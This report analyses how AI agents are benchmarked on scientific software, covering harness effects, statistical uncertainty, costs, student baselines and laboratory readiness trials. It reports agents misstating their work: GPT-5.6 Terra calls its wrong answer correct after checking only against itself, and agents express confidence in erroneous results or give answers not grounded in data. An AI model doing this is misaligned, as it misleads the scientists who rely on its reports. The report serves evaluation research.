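In the quasar task described earlier, GPT-5.6 Terra subtracted the background's uncertainty, 16.2788, from the photon count instead of subtracting the background itself. It entered the result, 1410.7212, in the answer file. Later it opened the file and described that number as the correct value, having compared it only with its own earlier answer.

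In the same task, GPT-6 Astra worked from the same results window, where the correct value was out of view above the visible text. Astra opened the file the program had written and read the value there. It had also read its measurement regions back from the program before relying on them. It got full credit in nine steps.

Independent evidence helps only if the agent revises its conclusions in response. In the Fluent task on a cylinder's drag, Kimi K3 and Terra both failed to select the cylinder's wall and misread the on-screen list as showing it selected. Fluent then reported a drag of zero, which is physically impossible for a cylinder in moving fluid.

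Kimi K3 concluded that the wall might not be selected, corrected the setting and got 1271.7 newtons. Terra also rejected zero as not credible, but it treated the setting as correct and looked for a fault in the flow data. It recalculated the drag another way and got the same 1271.7 newtons, but started the next stage without resolving the contradiction. Of the two, only Kimi K3 earned full credit.

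Opus 5 made a similar mistake in QuPath. It had to install an extension that aligns two images, and it copied the file into a folder where it guessed QuPath would look. At step 19, it opened the relevant menu, and the new command wasn't there. It kept inspecting the file and restarting the program, but the command was still missing at step 98. The run ended without an answer.

Astra dropped the same file onto QuPath's window, let the program install it and confirmed that the command had appeared before continuing. It finished in 31 steps. Fable 5.1 first used the same copying strategy as Opus 5 and restarted QuPath 13 times. It then entered the folder in QuPath's settings prompt, which made the extension available, and completed the task at step 84.

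## The effect of setup, chance and human baselines

Evaluators can raise or lower an agent's score considerably without changing the model, by changing the harness, the amount of history the model sees, the limits on steps and tokens, or any preparation the agent gets beforehand. Chance also affects scores, because many task groups are small and many published scores come from a single run.

### The program around the model

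In the experiment mentioned earlier, GPT-4o planned each step and a second model chose where to click. *ScienceBoard* gives these averages over four fields:

| Model that chose where to click | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o itself | 0.81% |
| UGround-V1-7B | 1.62% |
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B | 4.92% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 6.38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 16.96% |
| GUI-Actor-7B | 20.44% |

Some of the spread in scores may come from the harness, the code that joined the two models. It treated every coordinate from UGround and UI-TARS as a click, but it could interpret OS-Atlas's replies as clicks, typing or scrolling. UI-TARS can normally type and drag as well, so its low score may partly reflect this restriction to clicks.

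*OSWorld-Science* tries to remove such differences by running every model in the same agent program. The one exception, reported in an appendix, is Kimi K3, which ran in its developer's own program, so its score isn't strictly comparable with the other 11.

### History and reasoning effort

The same paper varied the settings for Claude Opus 5 on the 23 QuPath tasks, with one run per task. By default, the model worked at medium reasoning effort and saw the five most recent screenshots.

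| Setting | Score | Tasks solved | Average steps | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 44.1% | 8 | 27 | 13,800 |
| Low effort | 42.7% | 8 | 22 | 6,300 |
| High effort | 50.3% | 10 | 43 | 29,700 |
| Extra-high effort | 47.7% | 8 | 42 | 44,800 |
| Maximum effort | 59.7% | 12 | 44 | 59,300 |
| 1 screenshot | 35.2% | 6 | 52 | 24,700 |
| 3 screenshots | 47.7% | 9 | 36 | 19,300 |
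| 10 screenshots | 57.0% | 10 | 22 | 10,600 |
| 15 screenshots | 50.2% | 10 | 23 | 10,600 |

With more history, the agent finished sooner, probably because it could see its earlier actions and stopped repeating them. It also wrote less, though these figures don't include the extra screenshots it had to read.

The agent did better on eight tasks at maximum effort than at medium effort, worse on five and the same on ten. It solved one task with a script in 16 steps at medium effort, but at high effort and above it explored the interface until it ran out of steps.

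None of the differences from the default was statistically significant after correction. If a setting makes no difference, each task's gain could just as easily have been a loss of the same size, so the significance test randomly flips the signs of the tasks' changes many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the average change is at least as large as the observed one. With 22 such comparisons, including some with Claude Sonnet 5, the usual threshold of 0.05 drops to 0.05 / 22 ≈ 0.002. The smallest p-value was 0.04, for Opus 5 with instructions in French.

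The results for other languages suggest how large the chance variation is. Opus 5 scored 29.7% with Chinese instructions and 53.1% with Japanese ones, a wider gap than the one between the one-screenshot and ten-screenshot settings. The instruction language is unlikely to affect an agent's performance on pathology tasks that much. Much of the spread comes from two long tasks, each worth 4.3 points, that switched between no result and full credit.

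The paper's tests did not compare one screenshot with ten, because neither is the default. Applying the same test to the published task scores for this pair gives a p-value of about 0.009. But the pair has the largest gap of the ten possible pairs in the history experiment, and multiplying the p-value by ten to allow for this gives 0.09. More history probably helps, given the plausible mechanism, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

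A larger experiment could help show whether maximum effort improves results. If the true gain is 15.6 points and results vary as much across other tasks as they did across these, researchers would need about 90 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the gain in one planned comparison.

These settings also make models harder to compare. The main results used each provider's default effort, and one provider's default may allow much more reasoning than another's.

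### Step and token limits

A step limit stops agents that are stuck and caps the cost, but it also ends some runs just before the agent would have finished. In the QuPath experiments, Opus 5 averaged 57% on runs that ended within 20 steps and 3% on runs that used all 100. Hard tasks are more likely to reach the limit, so the low score doesn't prove that extra steps would be useless. At maximum effort, the agent completed the two long tasks in 73 and 79 steps, so both would have failed with a limit of 70. The effect can be much larger on longer workflows. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 earned more than twice as much partial credit with 500 steps as with 150.

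A token limit caps the length of each reply. If a model reaches the limit before it writes any code, the harness has nothing to run. ScienceBoard allows 1,500 tokens, while OSWorld-Science allows 16,000 and retries with double the limit if a reply is cut off.

ScienceBoard tested whether its limit held agents back:

| Token limit | Algebra (31 tasks) | Biochemistry (29) | Mapping (34) |
|---|---|---|---|
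| 1,500 | 13 solved | 18 solved | 4 solved |
| 2,000 | 13 solved | 17 solved | 4 solved |
| 2,500 | 13 solved | 19 solved | 5 solved |

A change of one or two tasks is too small to show that extra computation helps, though the paper describes the benefit as "tangible but bounded". The paper doesn't name the model and may have mislabelled results from screenshots plus the accessibility tree as screenshot-only results. Such a mistake wouldn't explain the four mapping tasks solved here, because in the main results GPT-5 solved none from screenshots and two with the tree added.

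### What a run costs

The last column below divides each model's average cost per task in OSWorld-Science by its average score, which gives the cost of one task's worth of credit:

| Model | Score | Cost per task | Cost per full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 73.7% | $6.50 | $8.80 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.9% | $6.70 | $11.60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.4% | $7.70 | $13.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.1% | $2.79 | $5.60 |
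| GPT-5.6 Terra | 31.8% | $2.00 | $6.30 |
| Kimi K3 | 30.2% | $11.70 | $38.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.3% | $3.60 | $13.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22.6% | $0.23 | $1.00 |

Luna is probably a bargain in statistics, where it scored 88% for about six cents a task. It may be less of a bargain elsewhere, because the table's costs leave out the time a scientist spends checking the results. If checking costs $10 per attempt, a full credit costs about $45 with Luna and $22 with Fable 5.1.

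The price also helps explain why evaluators often run each task only once. One pass through all 146 tasks costs about $950 with Fable 5.1 and $1,700 with Kimi K3. Running all 169 ScienceBoard tasks cost $45 to $86 with older models.

### Preparing an agent for the software

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CODA*, trained an agent on four of ScienceBoard's programs: KAlgebra, ChimeraX, GRASS GIS and Celestia. A planner based on Qwen2.5-VL-32B decides what to do, and a smaller model carries it out. Only the planner learns, in three steps:

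1. A language model invents practice tasks for each program, and the agent attempts them.
2. A judge model picks out the correct actions, and reinforcement learning rewards plans that lead to those actions. This produces one specialist planner per program.
3. The four specialists generate 770 successful runs, which serve as training examples for a single general planner.

The original Qwen model averaged 7.57% over eight attempts per task, the specialists 14.39% and the general planner 21.04%. If the 7.57% is for Qwen working alone, part of the gain comes from adding a second model.

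In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on five everyday programs from OSWorld, including the GIMP image editor and the VLC media player. The agent practised on tasks that became harder as it improved. Its success rate rose from 11.3% to 34.5%, averaged over three runs.

Both teams reported these gains on the programs their agents had practised on, so the results can't show whether the gains carry over to unseen software. CODA's general planner beat the specialist on all four programs, which may mean experience with one program helps with another. But it trained on successful runs chosen by the judge, and that selection could also explain the improvement. A better test would be to train on three programs and evaluate on the fourth.

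The tutorial library that Fu and colleagues built has the same limitation, because they made it for the same six programs they tested it on. Qwen3.8-Max produced the library, but it also helped GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.5, whose score rose from 9.17% to 24.29%. The average gain across the three models was 19.45 points. A laboratory using a seventh program would have to build a new library. Building the existing ones took an average of about 20 million tokens per program and required no retraining.

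The best ScienceBoard result from training is 54.0%, which Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *ScaleCUA* for an agent working from screenshots. They generated more than 24,000 tasks with automatic checkers and used nearly 3,000 of the best for reinforcement learning. The score would be evidence of transfer only if none of the training tasks came from ScienceBoard's programs.

Whether the prepared or unprepared score is more relevant depends on how the agent will be used. A pathology group that uses QuPath every day can reasonably train an agent on it, and should look at the score after training. The unprepared score is more relevant to someone who wants an agent for whatever program they need next.

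### How much could be luck

ScienceBoard has 29 biochemistry tasks, so each one is worth 3.45 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 20 of them, or 69%. If the tasks are a random sample of similar ones, a standard 95% interval for the true success rate *p* (the Wilson interval) is

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where p̂ is the observed rate, *n* the number of tasks and *z* = 1.96. With p̂ = 20/29, the interval runs from 51% to 83%.

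GPT-5.5 solved 12 of the same tasks, which gives an interval from 26% to 59%. The intervals overlap, but that doesn't settle which model is better. Because both models attempted the same tasks, the comparison depends on how many tasks only one of them solved. If Opus 4.6 solved all 12 of GPT-5.5's tasks and eight more, two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided less than 1% of the time. If instead Opus 4.6 alone solved 12 tasks and GPT-5.5 alone solved four, equally good models would produce a split at least that lopsided about 8% of the time. Evaluators can make this comparison possible by publishing results for each task.

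Repeating the benchmark shows how much an agent's score varies by chance on the same tasks. Fu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 three times without the library, and its average had a standard deviation of 0.48 points. The uncertainty from the choice of tasks is much larger, at roughly plus or minus 6 points. Repeated runs therefore give a precise score for these 169 tasks, but they can't show how the agent would do on a different set.

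Results for individual programs can still vary a lot between runs. VisualSkill, another method of learning from tutorials, averaged 52.7% on KAlgebra with a standard deviation of 11.3 points, so a single run could easily have made it look much better or worse.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If an agent has probability *p* of completing a task and makes *k* independent attempts, then

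- the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ;
- the chance of success every time is pᵏ.

With *p* = 0.8 and three attempts, these are 99% and 51%.

CODA's general planner succeeded on 21.04% of attempts but solved 39.96% of the tasks at least once in eight tries. The published figures also limit how often it could have succeeded every time. Let *x* be the percentage of tasks it solved in all eight attempts. It solved each of the other 39.96 − *x* at least once, so

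21.04 ≥ x + (39.96 − x) / 8

which gives *x* ≤ 18.3. The same agent could therefore have a score of 40%, 21% or at most 18%, depending on the definition.

The best measure depends on how easily the user can recognise a correct result. Lean can check eight attempted proofs automatically, so one valid proof is enough. A pathologist given eight different outlines of a tumour would have to examine them all to find the good one, so the success rate of a single attempt is more informative.

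### What the averages include

As mentioned earlier, ScienceBoard's overall score gives its six fields equal weight. For GPT-5.5 with screenshots, it is

(9.68 + 41.38 + 11.76 + 3.85 + 18.18 + 25.00) / 6 = 18.31%

The agent solved 30 of the 169 tasks, or 17.8%, so the weighting makes little difference here. But the weighting makes each scientific writing task worth 1.04 points of the total, compared with 0.49 for each mapping task.

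Two overall scores in ScienceBoard's main table appear to be swapped. The table gives UI-TARS-1.5-7B 2.69% and InternVL3-78B 5.46%, but the field scores average 5.46% for UI-TARS and 2.69% for InternVL3. CODA's table also lists InternVL3 at 2.69%.

Leaving out fields has a larger effect. CODA's average omits theorem proving and scientific writing, which raises Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 10.48% to 14.15% on the same results. CODA's table also lists Qwen2.5-VL-72B at 12.94%, although the four scores beside it average 16.29%. Using 16.29% reduces CODA's lead over that model from 8.1 points to 4.8.

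ScaleCUA's reported average is 54.0%, but weighting the six fields equally gives 55.23%. The published numbers would fit if every task counted equally and the evaluation had 21 theorem-proving and 15 writing tasks instead of 26 and 16, since 88 / 163 = 54.0%. If so, ScaleCUA attempted six fewer tasks than the other agents.

### The student baseline

ScienceBoard's human score of 60.27% comes from college-level students who were paid $10 an hour. They first studied the basics of each field and the software manuals. During the tasks, they could look up documentation but had to stay within a step limit.

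| Field | Students | GPT-5.5 with tutorial library | ScaleCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 74.2% | 80.7% | 67.7% |
| Biochemistry | 69.0% | 86.2% | 62.1% |
| Scientific writing | 68.8% | 31.3% | 86.7% |
| Mapping | 55.9% | 49.0% | 35.3% |
| Astronomy | 51.5% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Theorem proving | 42.3% | 7.7% | 19.0% |
| **Average over fields** | **60.3%** | **48.2%** | **55.2%** |

This baseline shows roughly what a prepared beginner can do. The students had read the manuals, so the fairest comparison is with an agent that has had similar help. The tutorial library reduces GPT-5.5's gap with the students from about 40 points to 12. The students' average is uncertain by about 7 points either way because of the choice of tasks alone, so ScaleCUA may be about level with them overall.

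The comparison doesn't show how close agents are to working scientists. A structural biologist who uses ChimeraX every week would probably score well above 69% on these tasks. The students' score isn't a ceiling, because the annotators carried out every task when they checked the benchmark. The students may have failed tasks because they didn't know the program, reached the step limit or had correct work rejected by a faulty checker, and the paper doesn't separate these causes.

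For each program, an expert baseline would need several people who use it in their own research, since one specialist could be unusually fast or careless. They should get the same instructions and starting files as the agents, be scored by the same checkers, and be allowed to use scripts if the agents are. A time limit would suit them better than a step limit, because people don't work by taking a screenshot and replying to it. A second specialist should review the failures for checker errors.

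A human baseline for ScienceBoard would be affordable. Its tasks take 124 seconds on average, so one pass through all 169 takes about six hours. With three specialists per task at $100 an hour, the working time would cost about $1,750, close to the price of one Kimi K3 run on OSWorld-Science. Recruiting the specialists would cost extra, and a baseline for longer workflows would be much more expensive.

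## What the scores say about automating research

A laboratory might read that an agent scored 73.7% on scientific software and conclude that it can hand over about three-quarters of its computer work. That conclusion depends on several premises:

1. The benchmark's tasks resemble the laboratory's work.
2. The checker tests whether a result is scientifically valid.
3. The agent can repeat its successes.
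4. Somebody notices the agent's errors before they become expensive.
5. Agents can also do what the benchmark leaves out, such as choosing questions, judging surprising results and running physical experiments.

The claim that agents can automate research depends on all five premises, but a laboratory that only wants help with one well-defined job can do without the last.

### Tasks from researchers' own work

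Terminal-Bench-Science probably comes closest to meeting the first premise, because researchers contributed its tasks from work they had done. One task is to classify 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained, using satellite images and an expert's written protocol. Another is to measure how far immune cells lie from melanoma tumours and determine whether the distance differs between patients who responded to treatment and those who didn't. Programs test the files the agents produce.

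The Terminal-Bench team received 920 proposals and included 70 tasks in the August 2026 release. Claude Opus 5 then had the best score, 30.0%. GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, reached 68.1%, according to the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page:

| Field | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 19 | 59.6% | 54.4% | 29.8% |
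| Physical sciences | 17 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 27.5% |
| Earth sciences | 8 | 79.2% | 62.5% | 45.8% |
| Engineering | 9 | 70.4% | 63.0% | 29.6% |
| Mathematics | 17 | 80.4% | 76.5% | 25.5% |
| **All** | **70** | **68.1%** | **63.3%** | **30.0%** |

These scores don't estimate the share of computational research that agents can do. Reviewers accepted a task only if a program could verify the result, which excluded most exploratory work. They also rejected tasks that the best models already solved easily, which excluded much routine work. The success rate might therefore be higher than 68.1% for a group that runs mostly routine analyses and lower for one that explores unfamiliar data.

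The selection probably exaggerates the recent progress too. The team calibrated the tasks against Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and tended to drop the ones those two models did well on, a disadvantage that later models didn't have. Still, selection alone is unlikely to explain a rise of 38 points within weeks.

Even a realistic benchmark may not predict results on a different kind of work. Claude Fable 5.1 beat Astra on OSWorld-Science, 73.7% to 57.4%, but lost to it on Terminal-Bench-Science, 40.0% to 68.1%. Part of the reversal comes from the chemistry tasks that Astra left unfinished, but a laboratory choosing between the two models would still pick a different one depending on which benchmark it used.

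### Which stages of research the benchmarks cover

Two other benchmarks cover stages of research that Terminal-Bench-Science and the graphical tests mostly omit. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) combines 11 benchmarks with more than 2,400 problems. Five involve finding or reading papers, others involve reproducing experiments or analysing data, and the last two require a complete software research project, from the idea to the written report. These full projects are only 80 of the 1,918 test problems, or about 4%. Bragg and colleagues tested 57 agents and concluded that AI was far from solving research assistance. Those agents date from 2025, so the benchmark's coverage is now more informative than its scores.

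*Benchmarking AI Agents for Addressing Scientific Challenges Across Scales* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) presents SciAgentArena, a benchmark of about 200 biomedical research tasks on subjects from drug molecules to patient records. It divides the tasks into data analysis, optimisation (such as improving a molecule), discovery (proposing hypotheses) and validity (judging whether a request makes sense).

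In this comparison, a dash means that the stage isn't among the benchmark's stated types of task:

| Stage | Graphical benchmarks | Terminal-Bench-Science | SciAgentArena | AstaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and reading papers | A few tasks | – | – | Yes |
| Forming hypotheses | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Judging whether a request makes sense | Some impossible tasks | – | Yes | – |
| Analysing data by computer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
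| Operating graphical programs | Yes | – | – | – |
| Running physical experiments | Simulated panels only | – | – | – |
| Writing up results | A few tasks | – | – | Yes |

The gaps in the Terminal-Bench-Science column are deliberate. The benchmark's goal is for agents to do demanding technical work so that scientists have more time to define questions, form hypotheses, and interpret, validate and communicate results.

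The 18 agents tested in SciAgentArena did best on well-specified data analysis. They had trouble improving molecules and algorithms, and tended to choose popular default methods regardless of the task. They used models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so newer agents may do better.

### Whether a correct answer came from the data

An agent can give the right answer without having worked it out from the data. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested for this with 18 questions about single-cell datasets, which record the activity of genes in individual cells. They removed the evidence for the answer in one version of each dataset, and in another they changed the data to support a different answer. They called an agent's answer "evidence-grounded" only if the agent did all of the following:

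- gave the correct answer with the original data;
- changed its answer, or said that the data couldn't settle the question, when the evidence was missing;
- switched to the new answer when the evidence pointed to it.

Agents based on Claude answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it. Only 41% of their answers were grounded in evidence. In one run, the agent had to name the gene that identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. Zhang and Li had deleted that gene, PECAM1, from the dataset. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but still chose it because it was the only option left, and the answer received full credit.

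Evaluators can't tell from the record of one run whether an agent's answer depends on the data, because two agents could take the same steps on the original dataset and then respond differently to a changed one. To find out, evaluators have to change the data and run the agent again.

Prior knowledge seems to be part of the explanation. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with anonymous labels in ten questions about genes, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%.

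The test behind the 41% figure may be somewhat harsh, because a biologist who found a famous marker gene in the wrong cell type might reasonably suspect a labelling error. An agent that reported this suspicion but kept the usual answer would still fail. But keeping the usual answer without mentioning the conflict is a scientific mistake.

The benchmark's official answers also had problems. Zhang and Li dropped four of the 22 questions that the data could settle, because the original data didn't support the official answer.

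The same doubt applies to graphical benchmarks. In the NMR task described earlier, Claude Opus 5 could have earned most of the credit from memory, without opening the spectrum. Terminal-Bench-Science's reviewers test each task with an agent that tries to cheat, and grading takes place outside the agent's working environment. These precautions make shortcuts harder, but they don't show whether an agent would follow data that contradicted its expectations.

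### Whether an agent can do it again

Terminal-Bench-Science runs each of its 70 tasks three times, so Astra's score represents 143 passes in 210 runs. That total is consistent with Astra passing all three runs on as few as three tasks or as many as 47. If it had the same 68.1% chance on every task, it would pass all three runs on about 22 tasks, since 0.681³ × 70 ≈ 22. The true number is probably higher, because an agent's successes tend to cluster on the easier tasks.

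The leaderboard's margin of error is also easy to misread. It lists Astra at 68.1% ± 3.2, which matches one standard error for 210 independent runs:

√(0.681 × 0.319 / 210) ≈ 0.032

But three runs of the same task aren't independent. If all three always gave the same result, there would be only 70 independent observations, and the standard error would be 5.6 points. The 95% margin of error for Astra's success rate on similar tasks is therefore between 6 and 11 points. Astra's 4.8-point lead over Opus 5.5 is weak evidence that Astra is the better model.

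Liu and colleagues also found that agents varied across identical runs. This matters less when the agent produces a reusable script, which a scientist can check once and run again on new data, than when the agent has to repeat the whole procedure for every sample. Small error rates can also compound over a long workflow.

### Noticing errors and paying for them

OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026) summarises eight projects in which researchers used coding agents to maintain, speed up or rewrite scientific software, mostly in the life sciences. Five teams used OpenAI's Codex alone, and three combined it with Anthropic's Claude Code. The agents handled specific requests well but couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically valid. They often expressed confidence in work that contained clear errors.

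The most successful approaches checked the agent's work against an external reference, such as the exact output of an existing tool or simulated data with known answers. The archangiumide run lacked such a check, and the agent tested a misread structure against itself. First versions often came quickly, but unusual cases and small numerical differences took much longer to resolve. Partial credit could make the work look nearly finished while these problems remained.

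OpenAI sells one of the agents, and the teams wrote their own case studies, so the eight projects are probably more successful than average. The weaknesses the teams report are therefore more convincing than the gains.

A simple model shows how much the value of an agent depends on catching its errors. Suppose a job takes *H* hours by hand and checking the agent's result takes *C* hours. The agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the check catches a share *q* of its failures, which a person then redoes by hand. Each failure that slips through costs *L* hours later. The expected time with the agent is

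C + (1 − p) × [qH + (1 − q)L]

Suppose an agent with a 68% success rate is given an eight-hour job, checking its work takes one hour, and a missed error wastes 80 hours. If the check catches 90% of failures, the expected time is 5.9 hours, so the agent saves about two hours. If the check catches only 70%, the expected time rises to 10.5 hours even though the agent's benchmark score is the same, and the laboratory would do better without the agent.

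Scientists already spend a noticeable part of the time AI saves them on checking its outputs. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week. Codreanu told *Scientific American* (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*) that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking AI outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. According to the article, the scientists came from online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users. The savings are also self-reported, and some of the researchers who ran the survey work for Google, which sells AI.

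People under time pressure may not check AI output at all. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes three teams who said that AI produced results faster than they could evaluate them. Across 33 logged interactions, the teams recorded accepting the AI's output once, modifying it five times and never rejecting it. They recorded no decision for the other 27. They may have evaluated some of those without writing it down, and three teams are too few to show how common the problem is.

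A larger study, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), analysed messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request needed more expertise. The messages don't include any checks the scientists made outside the chat.

### Questions, surprises and experiments

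There is less evidence on the earliest stages of research. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) asked agents to propose a mechanism that explains a set of observations. On one of the benchmark's two measures, the best configuration, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 22.7 points below the reference hypotheses on easy tasks and 32.1 points below on hard ones. Giving two other models written scientific guidance shortened their runs but didn't consistently improve their hypotheses.

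Choosing a research question also involves rejecting bad ones. In SciAgentArena, agents tended to carry out requests even when the scientific premise was invalid. A graphical benchmark would rarely reveal this, because nearly all of its instructions describe sensible tasks.

The experiment by Zhang and Li makes surprising results a particular concern. Important discoveries often begin with data that contradict what everyone expects. An agent that keeps to the textbook answer despite such data could score well on established findings but miss a new one.

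Owl-AuraID is evidence that agents can contribute to physical experiments. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) built the system, described in *Owl·AuraID 1.0*, for laboratory instruments whose control software has no programming interface. Robots handle the samples, an agent operates the manufacturer's software through the screen, and scripts analyse the measurements. An expert first demonstrates each procedure, and the system stores it as a reusable skill.

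Deng and colleagues report coverage of ten categories of instruments, with example workflows that include imaging, mapping chemical elements and determining crystal structures. So graphical control is useful on real equipment, and benchmarks that test it measure a skill laboratories need. However, this coverage does not show that the system operates each instrument reliably, which would require many repeated runs. The system also has expert demonstrations, which give it more help than most benchmark agents receive.

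Agents may eventually have less need to operate laboratory instruments through graphical interfaces. In August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification that lets agents operate microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms. If manufacturers adopt such standards, skill with graphical interfaces will matter mainly for older or closed instruments.

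Much experimental work remains hard to automate. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told *Scientific American* that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

These limits reduce the benefit of faster computer work. If a share *f* of a project's time goes into computer work and an agent makes that work *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

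1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

If computer work takes 40% of a project's time, an agent that does that work ten times faster makes the whole project only 1.56 times faster. Even an agent that did it instantly would make the project 1.67 times faster.

The survey by Codreanu and colleagues is consistent with this. About 44% of the scientists said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The answers can't show how much of the change AI caused.

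### What a low score rules out

A low score also doesn't reliably show that an agent lacks ability. GPT-5.5, working from screenshots, solved one of ScienceBoard's 26 theorem-proving tasks (3.85%).

On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra passed 80.4% of its runs on the 17 mathematics tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science. One of these tasks is to prove a case of the finite free Stam inequality, a specialised result about polynomials. The agent must write the proof in Lean, the language that ScienceBoard's tasks also use.

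The two cases differ in almost every respect:

- **Model.** Astra is newer than GPT-5.5.
- **Budget.** ScienceBoard allows 1,500 tokens per reply. Astra used about 13 million tokens per run, although that total probably includes text it read as well as text it wrote.
- **Interface.** GPT-5.5 saw only screenshots of an editor, while Astra worked from the command line.
- **Subject.** Only three of the 17 mathematics tasks are in formal mathematics and theorem proving. The others cover applied mathematics, operations research and statistics. Astra failed ten of its 51 runs, so it could even have failed all nine runs on the formal tasks.

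The contrast therefore can't show how much the graphical interface lowered GPT-5.5's score, but it does show that AI can do more in mathematics than a very low score on graphical theorem-proving tasks suggests. To measure the interface's effect, researchers could give one model the same 26 theorems and the same token budget twice, once through screenshots of the editor and once with direct access to the files and the Lean compiler.

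Low scores in other fields can have equally narrow causes, such as clicks in the wrong coordinate system or a licence dialog that the agent couldn't get past. A laboratory that can supply a command line or a better harness should give such scores little weight. They matter more for an instrument that has only a control panel, because the agent would face the same interface.

Success in formal mathematics is also weak evidence that agents are ready for other sciences. Lean can reject a faulty proof automatically, so a failed attempt wastes little beyond computing time. A prediction about what a protein does needs a laboratory test, and a wrong one can use up weeks of work.

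### Side effects that task scores omit

Most checkers examine only the result that the task requires. An agent could therefore get full marks and still cause damage elsewhere:

- It could save a corrected image over the raw data. A colleague who later applied the same correction would then do it twice.
- It could change a mapping program's default coordinate system, which would affect the next project.
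- It could expose a delicate specimen to an electron beam for too long while looking for the right focus.
- It could leave a detector in the wrong mode, so that the next user's measurements are wrong.

Deng and colleagues mention wasted samples, time and instrument resources as risks that distinguish laboratory equipment from office software. Simulated instruments can hide this waste, because an agent can restart a simulation with a fresh specimen any number of times. Similarly, evaluators restore virtual machines between runs, which makes comparisons fair but erases any damage before it can affect later work.

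Benchmark designers could measure many side effects by comparing the computer's state before and after each run:

unexpected changes = all changes − changes the task permits

A program can compute a short fingerprint of each file and compare the two lists of fingerprints. It can also export the settings twice and look for differences. Designers would have to permit harmless changes, such as those to log files and lists of recently opened documents, or the test would flag nearly every run. ScienceBoard's check for the deleted map point is a small version of this idea.

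Evaluations of agents that operate instruments need other measurements, such as the number of samples used, the hours of beam time and whether someone had to reset the equipment afterwards. It would be better to report serious side effects separately than to subtract them from the score, because quick successes on other tasks don't make up for destroying an irreplaceable sample.

### What a readiness trial would measure

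A trial in a working laboratory would answer the question more directly than another benchmark. It should cover one kind of job, such as outlining tumours in QuPath, and one agent with its harness and permissions. The jobs should come from the laboratory's recent work, including the messy ones. The laboratory would randomly assign each job either to the agent, with normal human review, or to the usual staff.

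Specialists who don't know who did each job would decide whether they would use the result. *DeltaScience* (2026) applies a related standard, asking whether an agent's work would pass scientific acceptance for later use. The trial should also measure:

- total staff time, including set-up, checking and repairs;
- errors that the normal review missed, which a second, independent analysis could reveal;
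- agreement between repeated runs on the same input;
- unexpected changes to data, software, samples and equipment;
- how often the agent stopped or asked for help when it should have.

The laboratory could test the last item by planting known problems, such as swapped sample labels, a missing calibration or an impossible request. It could also borrow Zhang and Li's method and reverse the evidence in a few datasets, with safeguards to keep the altered data out of real research. The first runs should use copies of the data and simulated instruments. If those go well, the agent could move on to real equipment with samples the laboratory can do without.

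Showing that serious errors are rare takes many runs. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit of approximately

r ≈ 3/n

After 30 runs without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 10%. A laboratory would need about 300 runs without one to show that the rate is below 1%. At five runs a week, that would take more than a year.

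By then the laboratory would probably want a newer model, and a new model or a software update could change the error rate. A practical compromise is to repeat a smaller set of tests after every change and keep reviewing a random sample of the agent's work. The tests will also need new tasks as agents improve. *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) generates these automatically from a recipe that specifies the question, the environment and how to verify the answer. For a readiness trial, a specialist should still check that the generated tasks resemble the laboratory's own jobs.
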